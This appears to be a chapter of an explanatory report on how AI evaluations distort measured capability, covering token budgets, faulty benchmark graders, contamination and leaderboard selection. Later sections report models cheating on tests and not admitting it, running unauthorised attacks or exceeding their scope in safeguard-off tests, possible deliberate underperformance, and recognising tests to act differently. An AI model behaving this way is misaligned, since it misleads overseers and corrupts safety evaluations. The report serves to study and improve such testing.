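A small token budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget, and the trend across the past year's models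 was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Keeping the same small budget every year therefore hides part of the progress that evaluators want to track, even though it looks fair.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks using deliberately simple methods. They raised the token limits, let models summarize their earlier work and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition, they told the model whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for software work, where a programmer can run the code to check it, but a doctor advising a patient has no comparable signal. A score from this condition could be higher than any the model would achieve for that doctor, even though it is still a lower bound on what the model can do with feedback.

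More spending doesn't always raise scores. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, AISI found that every model's score stopped improving within the usual budget. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sensibly concludes from this pattern that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the metric must account for spending.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point at which a larger budget no longer helps them solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can also make scores level off, so that point can be misleading. AISI has also found that software bugs sometimes prevent an agent from solving a task. For both reasons, its staff read transcripts as well as counting passes.

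Outsiders can also find what evaluators missed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits two users with first getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematics problem. Epoch then found that three models could solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own harness. Even after a thorough search, a better method may exist, and a model might be deliberately underperforming. Anyone using a low score to rule out a danger therefore needs a safety margin.

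### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities often also remove a product's protections. When AISI tested Astra before its public release, it switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. The test ran in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

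The 29.2% does not describe the product OpenAI sells, whose standard safeguards should block this behaviour. OpenAI made a similar point about other tests with reduced safeguards that summer. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a spokesperson says that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". AISI's conditions suit the worst-case question of what the model might do if the safeguards failed or somebody got around them. With the classifiers on, the testers would have learned mostly about the classifiers rather than the model. OpenAI's point would be a strong objection if AISI had instead wanted to know what ordinary users encounter.

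An estimate for the deployed product needs a separate test of the safeguards. If they stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks in the test and worked as well in real use, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3%. AISI warned that two further protections, isolating models and monitoring them, could become less reliable as models improve, so an old estimate may not hold for a new model.

Even with safeguards switched off, other test conditions can change the result. In its own test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised scope. Astra never did, while Sol did 48% of the time without production safeguards. AISI found the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct because the tasks and environments differed, but neither establishes which model stays within its limits more reliably in general.

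A test without safeguards can be too easy for a model in other ways. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that the results showed the models' minimum capabilities. But no security team was watching the network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

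The result is thus a lower bound on what the models can do in that simulation, but not on how often they would succeed against a real company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which makes sense once such an attack is plausible.

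## Scoring answers and combining scores

After a model finishes its tasks, a grader decides which attempts succeeded, and someone combines hundreds of these verdicts into one score. In coding and mathematics, the grader is usually a program. In 2026, several groups had experts recheck well-known benchmarks of this kind and found faults in a large share of the tasks, even though grading by program looks safe from error.

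### When correct code fails the test

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in a real open-source project. The model gets the bug report and the old code, but not the tests used to score its fix. The fix must pass both the tests that failed on the old code because of the bug and the tests that check that the rest of the program still works.

The original programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests look for a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the fault but names the function something else fails. The tests for a second task cover three faults, though its description mentions only one.

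OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and the company kept 500. For the new audit, it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required unstated details such as a function's name, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description had not requested.

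The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If correct fixes always failed those tasks, the highest score a model could earn on merit would be roughly 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A further gain of two or three points would therefore be very weak evidence of better coding skill. The audit does not give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the engineers did not review the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

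OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%). A review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

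OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but an outsider reached a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audits the whole set and classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's counts partly because OpenAI also included tasks with the opposite fault, where the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

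Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the leading model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete repairs that tests with poor coverage accepted, guessed the required names, or reproduced the original repair from its training data.

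### Wrong answer keys in mathematics and physics

In FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, which a computer checks. The check works only if the stored answer is right. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

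How Epoch AI can repair a score depends on where the fault lies. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults found in January 2026. One was in the grader, so staff could regrade the stored answers, and they found that five models had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had answered a different question and Epoch had to rerun them. It reran only models that had scored above 10%, so a weaker model had no chance to gain the point. On a test of about 50 problems, that could leave its score two percentage points too low.

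The full correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of Epoch's announcement. Someone relying on the old version would probably have chosen the best model at mathematics correctly, but would have underestimated how much research mathematics a model can do.

The most detailed audit is a Yale preprint, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists examined six physics tests. On four of them, the physicists looked only at questions where the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had up to five attempts at each question on two of these tests and one attempt on the other two. Reviewers then assigned each rejection to one of three causes.

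| Test | Questions | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 contained a mistake by the model. The other faults included errors in the answer key and in grading. One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, asks for a ratio of two quantities that are never negative. The answer key gave −√2, but the correct value is 2 − √2. A PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. Sol answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the key's √6*P*/18. The grading program gave no credit because it compares the form of the two expressions.

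The figure of 12 is less certain than it looks. Two reviewers read 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most disagreements were over whether the question or the grader was at fault, but in 22 one reviewer blamed the model. Adding all 22 to the 12 would give 34 mistakes by the model, which is still only 14% of the rejections.

Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the second figure covers only the 116 questions that the auditors kept. They dropped 86 faulty questions, all of which Sol had failed in the audit run. If Sol had also scored nothing on those 86 in the original evaluation, dropping them alone would have raised its score to about 82%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions, but say that Sol often gave a correct solution when the answer key was wrong. The auditors were right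 to drop the faulty questions, but nobody checked the answers that the graders had accepted, so any faulty questions with accepted answers stayed in.

Two other tests give better evidence, because the physicists reviewed questions regardless of how Sol had done and repaired most of the faulty ones. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they kept 49 of 50 questions, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, its score rose from 32.3% on all 70 challenges to 87.5% on the 54 they kept. Before they repaired any, Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they had audited when graded against answers they had worked out themselves. Even if Sol had failed all 14 unaudited challenges, it would have scored 66% on the full 70, about twice the published figure.

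The original scores were therefore poor evidence that leading models struggle with advanced physics questions. But the corrected scores do not show that models can do physics research. The same team gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### What misgrading does to levels and rankings

A simple formula shows how grading errors change a score. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

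observed score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and marked correct, and the second is the share that are wrong but marked correct. Suppose *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.02. A model with a true success rate of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 66.6%, and one with a true rate of 80% scores 56.4%. The better model still leads, but both scores are far too low, and the gap has shrunk from 15 points to about 10. No model can score above 70% by answering correctly, so progress will seem to stop there.

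As long as *a* and *b* are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, the model with the higher *p* always gets the higher score, so the order cannot change. But both models would fail a fixed requirement of 75% accuracy, even though their true accuracy is above 75%.

Now suppose the second model has learned which function names the faulty tests require, perhaps because old repairs were in its training data. Its *a* falls to 0.10 and its score rises to 72.4%, above the better model's 66.6%. Something like this probably happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not.

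Unequal errors can also arise without any such learning. Under PHYBench's original grading, with no partial credit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 39.5% and Sol 26.5%. After correction, Sol scored 90.2%, Gemini 89.9% and Fable 87.6%. If the corrected rates hold roughly for the full set of questions, the original grading rejected about 70% of Sol's correct answers but only about half of Gemini's. Sol may write its formulas in forms that the grading program handles badly. The corrected scores are too close to show which model is best, and dropping questions that Sol had failed may have raised its score a little, but grading errors caused almost all of Gemini's original 20-point lead over Sol.

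When models rarely succeed, the share of wrong answers accepted matters more. If the true success rate is 1% and the scorer still rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, the observed score is 2.7%, and about three in four of the apparent successes are false. This would be a serious problem for anyone looking for the first sign of a new ability. Agent tests can have a much higher rate of false successes. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, probably because the right outcome in the tasks they passed was to leave the bookings unchanged.

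Evaluators can estimate *a* and *b* by having people recheck samples of rejected and accepted answers. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and of the first four physics tests concentrated on failures. Such audits are good at finding correct answers that the grader rejected, but they find few of the wrong answers that it accepted, so their corrections tend to raise scores even if the grader errs in both directions.

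### Language models as graders

A program that compares numbers can't tell whether a reply to a customer is helpful, so evaluators often use a language model to judge that. Language models are also better at recognizing correct answers that are unusually worded. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules, 68% of the rejections the physicists reviewed were grading mistakes. On UGPhysics, where a language model assisted the rules, 14% were. The questions differ between the tests, so the language model may not account for the whole difference.

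Judges also make mistakes, such as favoring an answer because of its position or passing a reply because it contains a warning, both described earlier. Evaluators therefore compare a sample of a judge's verdicts with human verdicts. They usually report the percentage that agree, but this figure can be very misleading.

Suppose the retailer's staff recheck all 200 verdicts from their model judge. Of the 180 replies it accepted, they find 9 wrong, and of the 20 it rejected, they find 8 correct. The judge and the staff agree on 183 of 200 replies, or 91.5%. But the staff consider 179 of the replies correct, so a judge that accepted every reply would agree with them 89.5% of the time.

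Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of acceptance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₑ is 0.90 × 0.895 + 0.10 × 0.105, or 0.816, and kappa is about 0.54. The judge that accepts everything would get 0. Cohen's kappa is suitable when the same two graders score every item. If the number of graders varies or some ratings are missing, Caban recommends a more general statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and proposes a minimum of 0.80 when a score decides whether a system is deployed, well above what the retailer's judge would get.

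Many evaluators report no statistic of this kind. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found none in 26. Three language models that classified the same papers largely agreed with him. He chose the papers to illustrate particular failures, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

For most purposes, *a* and *b* are more informative than kappa. The retailer's judge rejects 8 of 179 correct replies, so *a* is about 0.04, and accepts 9 of 21 wrong ones, so *b* is about 0.43. These errors nearly cancel, so the reported accuracy of 90% is only half a point above the 89.5% that the staff found. That is an excellent estimate of accuracy on these questions, but the judge would be a poor filter for checking each reply before a customer sees it, because it misses nearly half of the wrong ones.

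It would also understate improvement. If an update raised the true rate from 89.5% to 97.5% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reported score would rise by about 4 points instead of 8. The reported change equals the true change multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, about 0.53 here.

The human verdicts are also imperfect. In the physics audit, pairs of reviewers gave the same label only 71% of the time, even though both saw an AI-generated preliminary review that may have swayed them in the same direction. When OpenAI compared its agents with engineers on SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named thin tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. If the engineers were right, the agents were weakest at finding the faults that let bad answers through. A sensible check would therefore include accepted answers and have people judge them before seeing the model's assessment.

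### What an average conceals

Averaging verdicts can hide what the user needs to know, even if every verdict is correct. The medical benchmark HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, separately scored the 332 that concern mental health. Across the systems tested, the mental-health scores ranged from 0.034 below the overall score to 0.047 above it, where 1 is a perfect score.

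These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. The researchers scored a sample of 500 conversations. If mental health had the same share of the sample as of the benchmark, about 33 of those conversations would have been about it, although the researchers may have deliberately included more. If scores for single conversations had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean for 33 conversations would be about 0.04, as large as most of the reported differences.

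The mix of topics is a more serious problem. Postpartum depression makes up 26.8% of the mental-health conversations (about 89), suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis 0.9% (about 3).

Suppose an assistant scores 0.60 on every other conversation and 0 on all 15 about suicidal crisis. Its mental-health score would be 0.573, and its overall score 0.598. A reader could not tell from either figure that the assistant failed every conversation about suicidal crisis. Reporting the mental-health score separately, as the analysis recommends, would help but would not be enough. A crisis service would need a separate result for suicidal crisis, based on far more than 15 conversations, before it could trust that result.

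The overall average can still show that an update has made a medical assistant generally worse, as long as the mix of topics stays the same.

An average score also depends on how hard the items are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of item difficulties, which can have gaps. If a mathematics test contained only school exercises and unsolved problems, a model could improve from the level of a good pupil to that of a doctoral student with almost no change in its score.

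### One number per model

Item response theory, which came from educational testing, deals with difficulty by estimating it together with ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied it to AI, with systems in place of pupils and tasks such as video games in place of exam questions. In its usual form, the probability that a system of ability *C* succeeds on an item of difficulty *D* is

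*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Here *g* is the chance of success by guessing, such as 0.25 for a question with four options. The slope α determines how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler version for whole benchmarks, and Epoch's Capabilities Index rescales and updates the results. They drop the guessing term and predict the average score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

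score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The subscript *b* stands for the benchmark, not the grader's error rate. Each model gets one capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* would not change the predicted scores, the researchers fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

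On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, a model with capability 2 should score 50%. With capabilities of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, it should score 82%, 95% and 99%. The three improvements in capability are equal, but the score rises by 32 points, then 13, then 4. The last improvement would therefore add little to a plain average of scores, whereas it counts the same as the first in the index.

The method can also compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Because the index can be computed despite these gaps, it is useful for following progress over several years, when old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them.

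The formula assumes that one number, *C*, can describe a model. Since every slope is positive in practice, a model with a higher *C* should beat a model with a lower one on every benchmark, and any exception counts as error. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Gemini models did the opposite on both. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

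A company that wants a model to read scanned invoices could therefore choose the wrong one by picking the model with the higher index. The assumption is even riskier for safety, where the AI Security Institute's analysis of eight benchmarks, described earlier, needed three factors.

It is also unclear what a combined score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, analysed a public leaderboard with the standard statistical methods for inferring abilities from scores. The dominant factor appeared to reflect mainly model size. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws. An index that mostly follows size can still track progress, but it gives little support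 to a claim about reasoning in particular.

The choice of data affects the index too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight, even though no answer has changed. Some scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Grading faults also affect the index, because the formula assumes that a strong enough model will reach 100%. If misgrading stops every model at 70% on a test, an excellent model's estimated capability would be only slightly above the test's estimated difficulty. Results from sounder benchmarks reduce this error but can't remove it.

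### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Giving each model several scores avoids assuming a single ability, but people who want a ranking then have to combine the scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A cardinal benchmark combines numerical scores, usually by averaging them. An ordinal benchmark ranks the models on each task and combines the ranks.

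In an ordinal benchmark, which combines models' rankings on each task, adding models that have no chance of winning can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, and B beats A on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then someone adds two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but rank between them on the third. A drops to fourth place on the third task, which raises its average rank to 2, and B takes the lead with an unchanged 1.67, even though neither A nor B has changed. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always avoid this problem.

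Averaging the scores avoids that reversal, because adding models doesn't change the existing models' scores, but it makes the ranking depend on how each task measures success. Suppose model A scores 80 and 40 on two tasks, and model B scores 60 and 56. A leads by an average of 60 to 58. If every score on the first task were halved, B would lead by 43 to 40, even though the order on each task would be the same. A grader that wrongly rejected half of each model's correct answers on the first task would have this effect, so grading errors that affect every model equally can still change the overall ranking.

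According to Zhang and Hardt, the combined rankings of existing benchmarks are highly unstable under such irrelevant changes. They also found that the more the tasks differ on which model is best, the more easily an irrelevant change alters the ranking. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for testing benchmarks, summarizes this trade-off. If every task puts the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the combined ranking, but one task alone would have produced it. When the tasks rank the models differently, the benchmark covers more abilities, but its ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

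An unstable ranking may therefore mean that the tasks measure different things, and dropping tasks to remove the disagreement would make the benchmark narrower. A developer who wants to know where a new model has become worse can keep the diverse tasks and read their scores separately. Someone who must choose one model needs to combine the scores, using weights based on the intended use. The retailer could count how many customers ask about returns, deliveries and faulty goods, and weight the scores accordingly. It should also set a separate minimum score for questions about dangerous products, because these may be only one in five hundred, and a model that got them all wrong would then lose just 0.2 points overall.

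## When the system or its developer responds to the test

The distortions so far come from how people build a test, so someone who has measured one can often allow for it when testing the next model. Suppose the retailer now gives its 200 questions to the assistant's supplier and promises a bonus for a higher score. Six months later, a new version has raised the test score from 90% to 96%, but accuracy in real chats only from 78% to 79%. The distortion has grown from 12 points to 17, even though the questions are the same.

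Here the supplier knew the test. A model can also respond to a test it has never seen, if it recognizes that it is being tested. In both cases, last year's correction may be badly wrong for this year's model. Contamination changes what a model knows when the test begins, and tuning means that a different model takes the test. During the test, the model may find a shortcut to the score, or behave differently because it has recognized the test.

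### Contamination

A model that met test questions in its training data can recall answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose a share *c* of the questions is contaminated and the model always recalls those answers. If it would otherwise get a share *p* of any set of questions right, then

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

If 30% of the questions are contaminated, a model with a true success rate of 60% scores 72%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 93%. The weaker model gains more, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If only one developer's training data contained the questions, the ranking can change too, because the contaminated 60% model would beat a clean model that scores 65%.

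The most direct check is a new set of questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after the model finished training. If the retailer's assistant scored 90% on the old 200 questions and 80% on 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the drop would be unlikely to be luck. Staff would still need to rule out the possibility that the new questions were harder. Developers can also search their training data for the test questions, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have the data.

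Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity tests, cites a study in which such agents found answers online to about 3% of benchmark questions. NIST CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its test logs and found several cases of what it calls "solution contamination".

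Contamination undermines any claim that a model can solve new problems. It does less harm when recall is part of the job. For example, if a shop's help page answers most customers' questions, the retailer has no reason to mind that the assistant has memorized the page, although its answers about returns may become outdated if the policy changes.

### Goodhart's law and Chatbot Arena

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. At first, a benchmark score tracks ability because most changes that improve a model also raise its score. Once a developer looks for anything that raises the score, it also finds changes that do so without improving the model. The retailer's supplier might discover that the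 model judge accepts any reply containing the reference answer, and train the assistant to paste the whole returns policy into every reply.

A developer can also raise its score without any training by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4.

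Suppose all 27 versions had been equally good, and random error had a standard deviation of 10 leaderboard points. The highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true level, while the score of a company that submitted one version would on average match its true level. Random error normally averages out, but it becomes distortion when only the highest score is published.

The real versions probably differed in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them was real, and the number of versions, 27, doesn't show how much Meta gained. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the part that came from luck. But if Meta had picked the version whose cheerful tone best suited the voters, they would reward that tone again. Training on data from the leaderboard can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues added such data to a model's training, its win rate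 on a similar set of prompts roughly doubled.

Outsiders can look for this distortion by giving the model a test its developer has not seen and by asking how many versions the developer tried. It mainly spoils rankings of models with similar scores, since a 20-point bonus can overturn a 10-point lead but not a 150-point one. A developer can still use the benchmark to choose among its own versions if it then tests the chosen version on separate questions.

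### Shortcuts to the score

A model can also reach a high score in a way the test's makers did not intend. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI counts a model as cheating when it reaches the goal by a shortcut that the task doesn't allow or that breaks a stated rule. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts their cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%.

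Cheating can inflate scores substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog version of *Every Model Cheats* for the security company Dreadnode, reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they passed without cheating in only 26.1% of attempts. Treating the pass rate as a measure of hacking skill would overestimate by more than half what the models showed they could do without cheating.

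An earlier audit found cheating in only 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since *Every Model Cheats* counts failed attempts to cheat and web searches whose wording shows what the model was looking for. It also covers more models.

The lower figure of 26.1% is also distorted, because it counts every pass that involved cheating as a failure. A model that looked up an answer might have found it without cheating if it had kept working. The rate with no shortcuts available is probably between 26.1% and 41.5%. To find that rate, evaluators would have to close the shortcuts and run the tasks again. METR has to make a similar choice about how to score cheating in its time-horizon tests.

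Asking a model whether it took a shortcut is an unreliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models' answers both acknowledged the shortcut and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they took it. AISI therefore combines human review of transcripts with monitoring by a language model. Instructions not to cheat help, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and anti-cheating prompts made four models cheat more.

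### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures this tendency. It defines cheating as an attempt to violate the expectation of honest work that an assignment sets. Each environment combines such an expectation with a honeypot (a planted clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat) and a list of the actions that count as cheating. In one environment, an agent enters a tournament to locate photographs from visual clues, and the photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails.

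The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematics, writing, protein design and board games, and its overall score gives each the same weight. In nine of them, a language model or a classifier decides whether the agent tried to cheat. The tenth measures how far a model shifts a probability estimate towards what the user believes or has invested in. Overall scores for the nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

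IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "the most trustworthy" because of its 11% average cheating rate. That is more than the result supports. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematics episodes, so a mathematician who wants independent proofs should not rely on the average. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

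The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Phan and colleagues left the ban on cheating implicit in most tasks, partly because stating it would suggest to the agent that somebody was checking. They then reran the tasks with one of two short reminders added.

| Prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 74.9% | 47.4% | 36.7% |
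| With "submit your own work" | 16.3% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 22.0% |
| With "Don't cheat!" | 13.1% | 58.9% | 2.8% | 17.0% |

With the original prompt, Astra looks slightly worse than Fable and Muse Spark, but with either reminder it has the lowest rate of the four models. Moving Muse Spark from its developer's harness to a general one also changed the ranking, raising its rate from 41.6%, the lowest of six models, to 96.6%, the highest.

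In at least five of the thirteen agent environments, honest work cannot satisfy the checker. The protein design checker accepts only the planted sequences, and the photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates instead of the camera's location. The agents don't know this, and the design shows what they do when honest effort keeps failing. The rates therefore don't measure the share of everyday tasks on which an agent would cheat.

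A different set of scenarios gives very different numbers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the safety firm Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini does badly on both tests, which is some evidence that it tends to cheat in general. CheatBench is useful for deciding which models' transcripts to check first and for testing whether a reminder works on a particular model. It can't show how much cheating has inflated a model's score on another benchmark.

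### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for signs of it in what the model writes or in its internal activity, or ask the model to tell tests from real use.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study that used 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. But all nine models guessed "test" too often. If a model suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, its suspicion creates little difference between its behavior in the two settings.

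Awareness of being tested can increase during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, report that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. OpenAI has since said that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An unchanged test can therefore become less informative with every release, because a newer model may notice flaws in a simulation that its predecessor missed, such as a tool that returns inconsistent answers.

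Making a simulation more realistic removes only some of the clues that a model is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish test awareness caused by an artificial environment from test awareness caused by the task itself. They built a simulation of a coding assistant and compared its transcripts with AISI's own real coding sessions. When both contained ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the simulation gave models opportunities to sabotage safety research, they recognized it much more easily.

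Souly and colleagues point out that a model's awareness of being tested need not distort the result if the task itself causes that awareness. If the model would meet the same suspicious task in real use, it would presumably become suspicious there too, and the test would still represent its behaviour. This argument helps with tasks the model will meet in use, but it helps little when the test concerns a rare, high-stakes situation that no deployed model has yet faced.

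### Whether recognition changes behaviour

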